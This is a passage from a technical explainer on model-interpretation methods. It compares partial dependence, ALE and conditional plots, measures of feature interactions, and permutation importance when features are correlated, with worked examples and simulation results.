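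| Plot for x1 | Formula | Change from x1 = 0 to x1 = 2, with ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0 |
| ALE | ½ρ(x1² − 1) | 1.6 |
| M | ρ·x1² | 3.2 |

In this example, the M plot changes twice as much as the ALE plot because it also includes the effect of x2. As x1 rises, the typical x2 rises too, and both changes affect the prediction. Each contributes ρ·x1 to the M plot's slope, while the ALE plot includes only the contribution from x1.

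All three calculations are correct, but they suit different questions. The PD plot averages whole predictions using the marginal rule, and the M plot does so using the conditional rule. The ALE plot describes the effect of small changes near real cases. With ρ = 0.8, cases at x1 = 2 have an x2 of about 1.6, so a small increase in x1 raises their predictions, while the same increase lowers predictions for cases at x1 = −2. For an individual case, the prediction follows a straight line in x1 with slope x2, which none of the three curves shows.

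Apley and Zhu suggest that the parabola may be more revealing than a flat line, but they don't argue strongly for this. They doubt that one feature's effect means much on its own when dependent features interact strongly. They call the debate "largely academic" because nobody should read these curves without also looking at the plot for the pair.

Grömping rejects this defence. She argues that it would also excuse M plots, because correlation affects the slopes in an ALE plot just as it affects the predictions in an M plot. In her simulated example, correlation leaves the slope of the true function's PD plot for x2 at 0.5 but bends the ALE plot. With a correlation of −0.9, the ALE plot's slope falls from 0.86 at x2 = 40 to 0.14 at x2 = 60. With +0.9, it rises from 0.14 to 0.86. Two hospitals using the same model could therefore get ALE curves that bend in opposite directions only because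 their patients differ.

This is a drawback for anyone who wants to describe the model separately from the data, but the slopes themselves are not wrong. With a correlation of −0.9, cases where x2 is 60 have an x1 of about 6.4, and the true function's slope for them, −0.5 + 0.1·x1, is 0.14. The PD slope of 0.5 applies to cases where x1 is 10, and almost no cases with an x2 of 60 have that value. Grömping's random forests also partly support ALE plots. In the forest whose PD plot was almost flat, the ALE plot rose about as steeply as it should through the middle of the range. She accepts that the problem seems milder for flexible models, but is not confident that ALE plots always estimate something reasonable.

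Drawing the PD and ALE curves on the same axes is useful because a clear gap between them means that the features are dependent and the fitted model has an interaction, perhaps only in regions without data. If the features are independent or the fitted model is additive, the curves agree up to a vertical shift, apart from differences caused by the coarseness of the ALE intervals. In Grömping's example with data on cars, the PD curve for horsepower from a linear model with interaction terms differs from that model's ALE curve and from both curves of a random forest. Her likely explanation is that the interaction terms become large for cars with high horsepower and small engines, which barely exist. A linear model with interactions can therefore also extrapolate badly.

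### How the intervals affect an ALE plot

The result of an ALE plot can depend on the intervals the user chooses. With a single interval that covers the whole range, step 2 moves every case from one end to the other. The result is then the difference between the two ends of the PD plot, and it relies on the same extrapolation. Narrower intervals keep the altered cases closer to real ones, but they contain fewer cases, so the averages are noisier. Apley and Zhu used 100 intervals for the bike data, which leaves about 170 hours in each for a continuous feature. It is sensible to draw the plot with two or three different numbers of intervals and to distrust any bend that doesn't appear in all of them.

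A yes-or-no feature has no nearby values, so the method loses its main advantage. In the pregnancy model from the first section, the only interval runs from "not pregnant" to "pregnant". Averaging over the ten pregnant women gives an effect of 0.4. Averaging over the 90 people who are not pregnant gives about 0.12, because 40 women contribute 0.4 each and 50 men contribute −0.1 each, and this calculation again uses predictions for pregnant men. Apley's formula assigns cases at the upper end to the interval, which gives 0.4, but other software may assign them differently. For a feature such as nationality or blood group, the user must first order the categories, and the curve depends on that order.

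### Splitting the data into regions

An analyst can divide the data into groups and draw a PD plot for each, instead of looking for a better average. Grömping drew separate plots for ranges of horsepower, a second feature that she chose by hand. Newer methods choose the groups automatically with a decision tree, whose branches also describe the groups in words. The analyst can build the tree to remove either dependence between the features or differences between the effects.

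The conditional-subgroup method reduces dependence by fitting a tree that predicts the plotted feature from the other features, so that within each final group the others add little information about it. The marginal and conditional rules then nearly agree within each group. In the pregnancy data, the tree would split by sex. Among the women, both rules give 0.2 for "not pregnant" and 0.6 for "pregnant". Among the men there is no effect to draw, because none of them is pregnant. An ordinary regression tree splits only on differences in the average of the plotted feature. A transformation tree models the feature's whole distribution, so it can also separate groups with the same average but different spreads. Neither tree removes a smooth correlation completely, because the two features remain correlated within each group.

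REPID (2022) splits the data on features other than the one plotted, to make the ICE curves within each group as similar in shape as possible. For f = x1·x2, with x2 equal to +1 or −1, a single split on x2 replaces the flat PD plot for x1 with one line of slope 1 and another of slope −1. GADGET (2024) extends the idea to other kinds of effect, including some that follow the conditional rule.

GRANITE, published by Herbinger and colleagues in 2026, treats these methods as special cases of a general one. The user picks two explanations that should agree, such as an M plot and a PD plot, or ICE curves and their average. For every candidate split, the algorithm recomputes both explanations on each side and measures the gap between them. It keeps the split that reduces the gap most, then repeats this within each group until it reaches a maximum depth or the groups become too small. In the toy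 model from the first section, 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, a split on X3 makes the M and PD plots for X4 the same. A split on X2 gives X1 a slope of 3 in one group and −3 in the other.

The researchers tested GRANITE on the Washington bike rentals, this time with a boosted-tree model and ten features. Over the whole data set, the M and PD plots for temperature and humidity differed widely at low and high values. After splits on the hour and the temperature, the two plots nearly coincided in every group. They also measured how much of the original gap between M and PD plots remained on data that the algorithm had not used to find the groups:

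| Model | After one level of splits | After two levels | After three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

Three levels of splits can give the user up to eight groups, each with its own plot per feature, and still leave a gap of 11 to 16 per cent. Interactions were easier to separate, and three levels of splits left only 3 or 4 per cent of the gap between the ICE curves and the PD plot. One of those splits separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

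Even when a group's M and PD plots agree, they can hide differences within the group. In the toy model, the M and PD plots for X1 agree before any split because opposite effects cancel in both. When the algorithm splits on the plotted feature, as it did with temperature, each plot covers only part of that feature's range, and a jump between two plots may come from other features. Herbinger and colleagues add that their method works best when effects change abruptly. Smooth changes may need many groups, and the method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases.

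### When a PD plot shows a causal effect

All of these plots describe a model, but people often want to know what would happen in the world if they changed something. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables”*, builds on earlier work with Trevor Hastie, who noticed with him that the formula for a PD plot is the same as a standard formula in causal inference, the back-door adjustment:

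E[Y(x1)] = E[ E[Y | X1 = x1, X2] ], with X2 drawn from its marginal distribution.

Here Y(x1) is the outcome a case would have if someone set X1 to x1. If the model predicts the average outcome correctly, it can replace the inner part, which gives the PD formula. This question requires the marginal rule because an intervention on X1 breaks its link to whatever used to determine it, even though the rule looks arbitrary as a description of the data.

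*Methods in causal inference. Part 1* sets out two conditions that the other features must meet for the equation to hold. None of these features may be an effect of the plotted feature, and together they must block every "back-door" path, meaning a path between the plotted feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the plotted feature. Such a path typically runs through a common cause. Zhao also requires overlap, which means that cases of every kind must have some chance of having each value of the plotted feature. Overlap fails in the same places where PD plots extrapolate. For example, we cannot learn from the pregnancy data how pregnancy would affect men, whichever formula we use.

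Suppose a model predicts a health-risk score as 50 − 2·(hours of exercise per week) + 0.5·(weight in kilograms). People who exercise an hour more weigh 3 kilograms less on average, partly because they also eat better. The exercise itself accounts for only 1 of those kilograms. The PD and ALE plots for exercise have a slope of −2, and the M plot has a slope of −2 − 1.5 = −3.5. The full effect of an extra hour on the score is −2 − 0.5 = −2.5, which none of the three plots shows. Exercise affects weight, so the first condition fails and the PD plot leaves out the benefit that comes through weight. The M plot wrongly includes the benefit of eating better.

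Zhao also gives ALE plots a causal reading. For a yes-or-no feature, the average change among cases that start at "no" matches the formula for a natural direct effect, which is the effect of switching the feature while everything it influences stays as it was. A curve for a continuous feature accumulates many such effects. This reading fails if something outside the data influences both the plotted feature and the others, even when the question is only how the model's output responds to its inputs. A PD plot can answer that question without any assumption about common causes.

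A causal dependence plot shows the −2.5 directly. The analyst supplies a causal model of the features, sets exercise to each value in turn, lets weight respond as the causal model predicts, and averages the model's scores. The analyst can then draw a second curve with weight held fixed to separate the direct part, −2, from the part that comes through weight. For effects on the outcome itself rather than on the model's score, *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* describes a related approach that uses a known causal network to decide which features to adjust for, instead of adjusting for all of them.

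The causal model can be hard to choose because data on the features may not be enough to determine it. Zhao gives an example with two independent features, x1 and x2, that are each +1 or −1 at random, and a model that returns x2. If x1 has no influence on x2, changing x1 does not change the output. But x2 could instead be the product of x1 and a third random sign. The data would look the same, but changing x1 would always reverse the output. The PD, M and ALE plots for x1 are flat in both cases. A causal dependence plot that shows only the average is also flat, because half of the reversals go up and half go down. To see the difference, the analyst would need the right causal model and a separate curve for each case.

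## Using pairwise plots, and the joint structure they hide

A pairwise data plot is a scatterplot of two features, and a grid of all such plots is a scatterplot matrix. A pairwise effect plot shows a model's output over two features, usually as a heat map. In the PD version, the analyst sets both features to a pair of grid values in every row, averages the predictions, and repeats this for each pair of values. With 50 values per feature and 10,000 rows, this takes 25 million predictions. Apley advises reading a single feature's effect together with the effect plot for the pair, because the pair plot can reveal interactions that a single curve averages away.

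Both kinds of pairwise plot combine cases that differ on the features not shown. A scatterplot of height and weight puts a child and an adult of the same height and weight at the same point, and a PD plot over height and weight averages the predictions for people of all ages. Structure that involves three or more features can therefore be invisible in every pairwise plot.

### Three features that look independent in pairs

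Suppose that three features, x1, x2 and x3, each take the value +1 or −1, and that their product is always +1. Only four of the eight possible combinations occur, each in a quarter of the cases:

| x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

An example is a lamp in a hallway with a switch at each end, where the lamp is lit whenever the switches are in the same position. The switches are x1 and x2, with +1 for up, and the lamp is x3, with +1 for lit.

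In the scatterplots of x1 and x2, x1 and x3, and x2 and x3, each of the four corners holds a quarter of the cases. The plots look exactly as they would if the features were independent, and all three correlations are zero, even though any two of the values determine the third.

A record with both switches down and the lamp off has a product of −1, so it must come from a fault or a recording error. But in each of the three scatterplots it falls in the bottom-left corner with a quarter of the normal cases, so it doesn't look unusual in any of them.

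In general, the distributions of all the pairs do not determine the joint distribution. For three features of this kind, the probabilities

p(x1, x2, x3) = (1 + t·x1·x2·x3) / 8

produce the same three scatterplots for every t from −1 to 1. With t = 0 the features are independent, and with t = 1 they behave like the lamp. Continuous features can do the same. If x1 and x2 are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and x3 is the fractional part of their sum, all three scatterplots are evenly filled squares, although x1 and x2 fix x3 exactly.

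Marginal and conditional explanations can disagree even when such plots show no dependence between any pair of features. For example, suppose a model returns x2·x3 and ignores x1. In the lamp data, x2·x3 always equals x1, so the M plot for x1 rises from −1 to 1, while the PD plot correctly stays flat at 0. The two explanations are certain to agree only if x1 is independent of the other features taken together, which pair plots cannot establish.

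Scatterplots can also mislead about the two features they do show. In *Copula-based statistical dependence visualizations*, Erdely and Rubio-Sánchez (2022) generated pairs of independent features whose values bunch together in different ways, and report that people generally see some relationship in the plots. They recommend plotting ranks instead of raw values, which spreads each feature evenly and leaves only the dependence between the two. Ranks make a single scatterplot easier to judge, but they would not show how the lamp works, because its features are independent in pairs.

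### Effect plots that are flat for every pair

Now let the three features be independent, so that all eight combinations occur equally often, and take the model f = x1·x2·x3. The height of the PD plot for x1 and x2 at the corner (+1, +1) is the average prediction when both features are set to +1 in every row. Each prediction then equals x3, which is +1 in half of the rows and −1 in the other half, so the average is 0. The other three corners also give 0, and so do the plots for the other pairs and for single features. All six plots are flat, even though changing any one feature always reverses the output.

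ICE curves show that x1 interacts with something, because half of its curves rise and half fall. The usual next step, colouring the curves by a second feature, doesn't reveal the interaction here. The slope for each case is x2·x3, so the curves with x2 = +1 still go in both directions, and colouring by x3 fails in the same way. The analyst would have to colour by the combination of x2 and x3.

The same model returns 1 for every case that occurs in the lamp data. But its PD plots for single features and pairs are flat at 0, a value the model does not return for any combination. The plots are flat because the marginal rule mixes possible and impossible combinations in equal parts.

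### Three-way and four-way interactions in fitted models

Exact cancellation like this is rare outside constructed examples, but partial cancellation can be almost as misleading. *Function Trees* (Friedman, 2024) represents a model as a tree in which every node below the root holds a function of one feature. Each term of the model is the product of the functions along the path from the root to a node, and the prediction is the sum of these terms. A path with three different features represents a three-way interaction.

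Friedman tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases whose outcome includes the term

15(x4 + 0.4)(x5 − 0.6)(x6 + 0.2).

The coefficient of x4·x5 in this term is 15(x6 + 0.2). Since x6 has a mean of 0, the coefficient averages 3, and a pairwise PD plot of x4 and x5 shows only this weak average interaction. At x6 = 2 the coefficient is 33, and at x6 = −2 it is −27. Friedman's plots at those two values show strong interactions in opposite directions. He warns that someone who saw only the average would think x4 and x5 influence the outcome separately.

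Since x6 has a variance of 0.5, only about one case in 200 lies outside the range from −2 to 2, but ordinary values produce a milder version of the same problem. The coefficient is about 13.6 when x6 is one standard deviation above its mean and about −7.6 when x6 is one standard deviation below it. The coefficient is negative in almost 40 per cent of cases.

Friedman found a similar pattern in real data. He fitted a function tree to 17,379 hours of bike rentals in Washington and found a three-way interaction between the hour, the temperature and whether the day is a working day. A single heat map of hour and temperature averages the patterns for working and non-working days, which differ substantially. To check that such interactions were not accidents of one sample, he refitted the model to 50 resampled data sets with different limits on its complexity. Forbidding three-way interactions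 made predictions on held-out data worse.

The strongest three-way interaction in the bike data involves the hour, the day of the week and the working-day indicator, but part of the measured interaction may rest on extrapolation. No Saturday or Sunday in the data is a working day, yet a PD calculation that sets every row to Sunday includes working Sundays. Friedman repeated his analyses with a measure that accounts for dependence between features and got nearly identical summaries, which is some reassurance.

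Data on how long a graphics processor takes to multiply two matrices contain a four-way interaction. The data cover 241,600 runs with 14 adjustable settings. Two of the interacting settings control the size of the blocks into which the program divides the matrices, and the other two control the size of the groups that process them. Running time rises very sharply when both group sizes are largest and both block sizes are smallest. A heat map of any two of these settings averages over the other two, which blends that combination with others. A series of heat maps at different values of a third setting still averages over the fourth, so it cannot show the whole interaction.

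To make the pattern visible, Friedman fitted a second model without this four-way interaction and subtracted its predictions from those of the full model. He plotted the difference over the two block sizes in nine heat maps, one for each combination of group sizes. The differences are small except where the first group size is at its largest. This works because each of the four settings has only a few possible values.

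### Measuring interaction strength

An analyst can measure interactions before deciding what to plot. If two features do not interact, their two-feature PD function is the sum of their one-feature PD functions, once each has been shifted to have a mean of zero. The difference

PD(xj, xk) − PD(xj) − PD(xk)

is therefore a measure of their interaction at each point. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turn it into a single number, the H statistic:

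H²(j, k) = Σ [PD(xj, xk) − PD(xj) − PD(xk)]² / Σ PD(xj, xk)²,

where both sums run over the cases. H² is the share of the variation in the two-feature PD plot that the one-feature plots leave unexplained. It is 0 for x1 + x2. For x1·x2 with independent features centred on zero, it is 1.

They also define a version that tests whether one feature interacts with any of the others. It compares the full prediction with the sum of that feature's PD function and the joint PD function of all the remaining features. A third version tests for an interaction among three features after subtracting the effects of single features and pairs.

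For f = x1·x2·x3 with independent features, the pair statistic is 0 divided by 0, because the PD functions for all pairs and single features are zero. The one-against-all statistic is 1 for each feature, and the three-feature statistic is also 1. Friedman and Popescu suggest using the one-against-all statistic to find features that interact, then using the pair statistic to find their partners, and then testing for three-way interactions among features that have several partners. Here the search would stop at the second step, because no pair shows an interaction. An analyst who finds a feature with a high one-against-all value and no partner should go straight to the three-feature statistic.

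Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, treat flat PD plots as a sign of low importance and build an interaction measure from the spread of two-feature PD values. Those values are all 0 in this example, so their scores would not detect the joint structure.

The denominator of H also makes it misleading in less extreme cases. For f = 10·x1 + 0.1·x2·x3, again with features that are +1 or −1 at random, the pair statistic for x2 and x3 is 1, the highest possible value. Yet their term changes the output by only 0.1 in either direction, while x1 changes it by 10. To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu recommend dividing by the variation in the whole model instead, which reduces H here to about 0.01.

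The practical difference is large. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* reports a simulation in which only one pair of features truly interacts.

In this 2021 paper, the ordinary H statistic for the fitted models is high for the right pair but also for many pairs of pure noise features. Omitting the division removes most of these false positives, but when two of the features are correlated, a moderate false interaction between them remains.

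Dependence between features causes this last error. If x1 and x2 are almost equal in the data, then x1·x2 is almost equal to x1², and a model may learn the product even though the outcome depends only on x1². The H statistic then correctly detects an interaction in the model, but the process that generated the data has no such interaction. Friedman and Popescu discourage such models by favoring repeated splits on the same feature within a branch when building trees.

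They also describe how to judge whether H is large enough to matter. The analyst fits a model without interactions, generates artificial outcomes from it, refits the full model to those outcomes and recalculates H. Repeating this many times shows how large H can get from chance and correlations between the features alone.

### Two-feature ALE plots

A two-feature ALE plot reduces the extrapolation in these calculations. Apley divides the plane of two features into rectangular cells. For every case in a cell, the model makes four predictions, one at each corner, with the case's other features unchanged. If the cell runs from a to b on x1 and from c to d on x2, the interaction for that case is

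[f(b, d) − f(a, d)] − [f(b, c) − f(a, c)].

This is the change in the effect of x1 as x2 moves from c to d. The analyst averages it over the cases in the cell, adds up the averages across the cells and subtracts any remaining one-feature effects. For an additive model the result is zero everywhere, however strongly the features depend on one another.

An ALE plot of two features needs four predictions per row, however many cells the grid has. For 10,000 rows that is 40,000 predictions, compared with 25 million for a PD plot with a 50-by-50 grid. Apley compared the two methods on census data about 30,162 people, using a boosted-tree model of whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. The plots for age and weekly working hours were nearly identical, but the ALE plot took about 15 seconds with a 50-by-50 grid, while the PD plot took about 35 minutes with a 20-by-20 grid.

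An ALE plot of a pair of features is easy to misread because it shows only their interaction. In the census model, going from 35 to 80 working hours lowers the interaction part by 0.5 log-odds for 75-year-olds and raises it by 0.3 for 25-year-olds. Longer hours still raise the predicted chance of a high income for both groups. Adding the one-feature effect of hours gives a total increase of about 0.6 for 75-year-olds and about 1.4 for 25-year-olds.

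Another difficulty is that some grid cells contain no cases. The calculation adds up averages across the grid, so it needs a value for these cells too, but they have no data to average. Apley marks them in black. A coarser grid leaves fewer cells empty but moves cases further from their real values.

*2D Feature Effects*, a documentation page for the Python package scikit-explain, recommends two-feature ALE plots for identifying interactions, especially between correlated features. It correctly notes that the plot is zero everywhere if the two features do not interact. But the plot can also be zero everywhere when they do. For the model x1·x2·x3 with independent features and x3 averaging zero, the interaction between x1 and x2 for each case is the area of its cell multiplied by x3, which averages to zero. Apley's guarantee that the plot correctly recovers a two-way interaction applies only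 to models without higher-order interactions.

### Slices at fixed values of other features

A slice holds a third feature at one value instead of averaging over it. For x1·x2·x3, the slice at x3 = +1 shows the product x1·x2, and the slice at x3 = −1 shows the same pattern with its sign reversed. Slicing also works on the data. Among lit lamps, the scatterplot of the two switches has points only in the two corners where their positions match, and among unlit lamps it has points only in the other two.

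A conditioning plot, or coplot, arranges several slices side by side, each for a different range of the third feature. The R package condvis, described in *Conditional Visualization for Statistical Models* (O'Connell, Hurley and Domijan, 2016), lets the user choose slices interactively. It fixes all but one or two features at chosen values, draws the model's predictions over the rest, and adds the real cases whose fixed features are close to those values, with darker points for closer cases.

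Their example uses data on smoking and lung function in children. A plain plot suggests that smokers have better lung function, because it ignores age and height. The researchers fitted a model with age, height, sex and smoking. In a slice at age 14 and a height of 67 inches, the model predicts slightly worse lung function for smokers, and nearby cases support this. In a slice for six-year-old girls 55 inches tall, it predicts better lung function for smokers, but that slice contains no smokers, so the prediction is extrapolation. A PD plot would have included this prediction in its average without showing that it was extrapolated.

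To explain one prediction, the analyst can vary the two plotted features and fix the others at that case's own values. The plot then shows exactly how the model's prediction for that case would change, including the effect of any interactions with the fixed features. At least one point on the plot is a real case, but other regions may contain none.

In *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021) applied slices to a random forest for daily bike rentals. The PD plot of temperature and humidity showed more rentals above 12 °C and a drop when humidity exceeded 80 per cent. Humidity hardly mattered in the slice for spring 2011, but high humidity reduced rentals in the slice for autumn 2012. The PD plot could not show this difference because it is an average.

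The pattern is in the forest's predictions, but it may not be true of cyclists. Guided by the slices, the researchers built a simpler model in which temperature interacts separately with humidity and with season. Its typical error on held-out data was 670 rentals, compared with 748 for the forest. Seeing a three-way interaction in a slice is therefore a reason to test it, for example by comparing models with and without it.

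Slices become thin as the number of features grows. Hurley and colleagues counted how many cases fell within one standard deviation of a slice in data sets with 2,000 rows and 15 numerical features:

| Data | Average cases, slices through random cases | Average cases, slices through cluster centres |
|---|---|---|
| House sales in Ames, Iowa | 16.0 | 33.6 |
| Decathlon results | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| Simulated independent normal features | 1.0 | 1.8 |

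In the simulated data, a slice through a random case typically contained only that case. Real data are more clustered, so slices through cluster centres contain more cases, and the newer version of the package, condvis2, can show a series of these slices. It can also show slices through cases where the model predicts badly or where two models' predictions differ. The researchers consider the method practical for up to about 30 features.

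The number of plots grows quickly too. Thirty features form 435 pairs, and slicing each pair at three values of each remaining feature takes 36,540 plots, which would still cover only three-way interactions. *VINE* (Britton, 2019) reduces the search by automatically grouping similar ICE curves and describing each group with a rule, much like the region-splitting methods in the previous section. The curves come from the marginal rule, so the groups can reflect extrapolation as well as real differences.

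### Calculating interactions of every order

Another option is to calculate the higher-order terms directly. The three-way term for a case is

PD(x1, x2, x3) − PD(x1, x2) − PD(x1, x3) − PD(x2, x3) + PD(x1) + PD(x2) + PD(x3) − mean prediction,

with uncentred PD functions, and terms of higher order follow the same alternating pattern. For x1·x2·x3 with independent features, the three-way term at (+1, +1, +1) is 1 and all lower terms are 0, so the calculation finds exactly the interaction that every pairwise plot misses.

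A full search for interactions is slow because there are so many combinations of features to check. For a simulated data set with 30 features and 20,000 rows, Friedman estimates that a search up to order four would take about 36 days on a laptop, even if each PD function averaged over only 1,000 rows. Removing features with low one-against-all values first would cut this to about 30 minutes. With a function tree, which took 14.5 seconds to build, the search took half a second.

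That speed depends on the tree having found the interactions. The algorithm adds one single-feature function at a time and stops when accuracy no longer improves. For a perfectly balanced x1·x2·x3, no first function would reduce the error, so the tree would remain a constant. In Friedman's example, the offsets 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2 give each feature some effect of its own, so a first function can reduce the error.

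*WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) avoids this difficulty for models that already consist of decision trees. Its algorithm follows each path from the root of a tree to a leaf. Only features on the same path can interact within that tree, so the algorithm can skip most combinations. On a fraud-detection data set with 472,432 rows and 397 features, it calculated the interaction terms of every order for every row in less than five minutes. The researchers estimate that the previous best method would have needed more than a million years. PD values for all pairs of features, at five values each, took 19 seconds, compared with an estimated 35 days for scikit-learn.

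These results are for 100 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Part of the computation grows as 4 to the power of the depth, so doubling the depth to 12 multiplies that part by more than 4,000. Storing all the terms also takes a lot of memory, and the method does not apply to neural networks. Even when every term is available, people still have to interpret them, and there is no simple way to plot a four-way term.

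Faster calculation also does not solve the problem of dependence between features. For the model x1·x2·x3 and the lamp data, the mean prediction is 1, while every PD value for a single feature or a pair is 0. For each real case, the formula then gives −1 for every single feature, +1 for every pair and 1 − 0 + 0 − 1 = 0 for the triple. The calculation therefore shows no three-way interaction in any case that occurs, even though the model is purely a three-way product.

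### When pairwise plots are enough

Pairwise effect plots are sufficient when the model has no interactions among three or more features and the plotted features depend little on the rest. Averaging over the other features while x1 and x2 are fixed leaves the joint term in x1 and x2 unchanged. A term in x1 and x3 averages to a function of x1 alone, so it cannot distort the interaction between x1 and x2. The plot shows that interaction correctly, apart from the effects of the single features.

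Some models satisfy the first condition by design. Trees with at most two splits on any path, and sums of such trees, cannot contain three-way interactions. Britton describes another such model, the GA²M, which adds up functions of one or two features. For other models, an analyst can fit a version restricted to pairwise interactions and compare its accuracy on held-out data with the full model's. If the restricted version predicts equally well, it can replace the full model, and pairwise plots will describe the restricted version completely.

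Many real problems are simple enough for pairwise plots. Friedman found only additive effects or a few two-way interactions in many of the public data sets he tried. In simulated data from a robot arm, his method selected two of 32 inputs, a torque and a joint angle. These explained 97 per cent of the variation in the arm's acceleration, so one heat map of the two shows nearly everything that matters.

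Pairwise data plots can also be sufficient. If the features are jointly normal, their means, standard deviations and pairwise correlations determine the whole joint distribution. But features can have normal-looking histograms and scatterplots without being jointly normal.

The condition on dependence matters because a flexible model can be wrong in regions without data, even if the true function has no interactions beyond pairs. By default, scikit-explain draws the real cases on top of its ALE heat maps, which reveals any empty corners in the plane of the two plotted features. The overlay cannot show whether a third feature also makes the altered rows implausible, so the analyst still has to check the distance from each altered row to the nearest real case.

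## Ranking features by importance when they are correlated

An importance ranking gives each feature a single number, usually the amount by which a model's predictions get worse without that feature's information. To remove that information, the analyst has to replace the feature's values, and so must again choose between the marginal and conditional rules.

### Permutation importance

The most common method is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. It works by shuffling a column:

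1. Measure the model's error on a set of cases, preferably cases outside the training data.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among the cases and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the model on the altered rows and measure the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. The difference is the feature's importance.
5. Repeat with new shuffles, average the results, and go on to the next feature with the column restored.

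With squared error, the score for feature j is

(1/N) · Σ { [y_i − f(x'_i)]² − [y_i − f(x_i)]² }, summed over i = 1 to N,

where x'_i is row i with the shuffled value of feature j. The version in scikit-learn starts from a score such as accuracy, where higher is better, and subtracts the average score after shuffling from the original one.

This is a marginal explanation. Shuffling preserves the feature's marginal distribution but breaks its link to the outcome and to every other feature. In the notation of the first section, C contains only the feature under study and S contains all the rest. In the pregnancy data, a shuffle moves an average of five of the ten pregnancies to men.

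Hooker and Mentch prove that, for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance score on the training data is 2·b²·Var(x_j), where b is the coefficient of feature x_j. This formula does not include the correlation between features.

### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch used this result as a yardstick in a simulation with the outcome

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

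Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The researchers set the correlation between x1 and x2 to either 0 or 0.9; all the other features are independent. They trained random forests, neural networks with 20 hidden units, and linear models on data sets of 2,000 cases, then ranked the features by permutation importance.

Without correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features by coefficient, with x1 to x5 tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also frequently ranked the pair above x9, which has a coefficient of 1.2. This is a large mistake, since the formula gives x9 a score of 0.24 and x1 0.167. The linear models kept the correct order.

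The paper is inconsistent about how many times the researchers repeated the simulation, giving 50 simulations in the text and 10 models in the caption of the main chart. The version published in 2021, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, adds Siyu Zhou as an author and has the same simulation and discrepancy. It also separates the question of which importance measure suits the purpose from the question of how much extrapolation biases the estimate.

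More data reduced the problem but did not always remove it. In a second experiment, the researchers lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, so that both should rank below x3, x4 and x5, and varied the sample size from 100 to 5,000 cases. The pair's excess importance disappeared in the larger samples when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong. Under strong correlation, the pair's average rank, counted from the least important feature, never fell below 5, when it should have been 4.

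### How an irrelevant feature gains importance

In a smaller simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the outcome is x1 plus a little noise. The feature x2 plays no part in the outcome but has a correlation of 0.9 with x1. They trained random forests on 200 such cases and found that x2 still received substantial importance.

Suppose both features are 0.1 for some case and the outcome is about 0.1. Shuffling may change x2 to 0.9, which moves the case into a region with no training data. Since x1 and x2 are nearly interchangeable in training, some trees split on x1 in that region and others on x2. Trees that split on x1 still predict about 0.1, but trees that split on x2 group the case with real ones near (0.9, 0.9) and predict about 0.9. If there are equal numbers of each, the forest predicts about 0.5. Its error grows by about 0.4, even though the change in x2 would not affect the true outcome.

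The score correctly reflects the forest's use of x2 but misrepresents the process that generated the data. For the ten-feature simulation, where x1 and x2 both matter, the researchers also explain that the two features rise and fall together, which strengthens their joint signal, so the trees split on one or the other more often than on an independent feature.

Different neural networks make different predictions in the corners of the feature space that contain no data, as they did in Apley's simulation. Because the errors are squared, predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low both add to a feature's measured importance.

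How much correlation distorts a neural network's importance ranking depends on how well the network fits the data. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation 50 times with different software. The correlated pair gained importance in the random forests but hardly any in the neural networks. The networks explained about 99 per cent of the variation in new data, compared with 85 per cent for the forests. A network that has learned an almost exactly linear function will probably also extrapolate well.

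Shuffling can also make correlated features look less important than they are. In a scikit-learn example with many correlated features, shuffling any one of them lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.012, which would suggest none of them matters. A forest that splits on several nearly identical features can still use the others when one is shuffled.

### Dropping a feature and retraining

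The most direct way to avoid artificial cases, such as impossible combinations of feature values, is to delete the feature, train a new model without it, and compare the two models' errors on held-out data. This method, called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), requires 30 extra models for 30 features. Each new model can also use the remaining features differently, so the result measures how much the feature improves the predictions the learning method can produce, rather than how much the original model relies on it.

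Hooker and Mentch also tried shuffling a column and then training a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of features the same. They tested this with a random forest on the Washington bike rental data. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low after retraining, probably because the feels-like temperature and the season carry much of the same information. An analyst who selected features by the ordinary ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which was more useful to the retrained model.

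### Conditional permutation

Conditional permutation importance keeps the original model and replaces each value of a feature with a draw from that feature's distribution given the case's other features. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for these methods, traces the idea to work on random forests by Carolin Strobl and colleagues in 2008. In the pregnancy data, this means shuffling "pregnant" separately among women and men, so no man is recorded as pregnant. If the model does not use a feature, replacing its values leaves the predictions unchanged and the score is zero, whereas an M plot can still show an effect for that feature.

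Continuous features are harder to handle because few cases match on all the other features. One solution is to predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. Du, Roeder and Wasserman point out in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) that this is valid only if the errors are independent of the other features. If a feature must lie between 0 and 1, adding a shuffled error to a prediction near 1 can produce a value above 1.

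Borgonovo and colleagues, who wrote their paper for a 2024 competition and posted it in 2026, prevent this by working with ranks:

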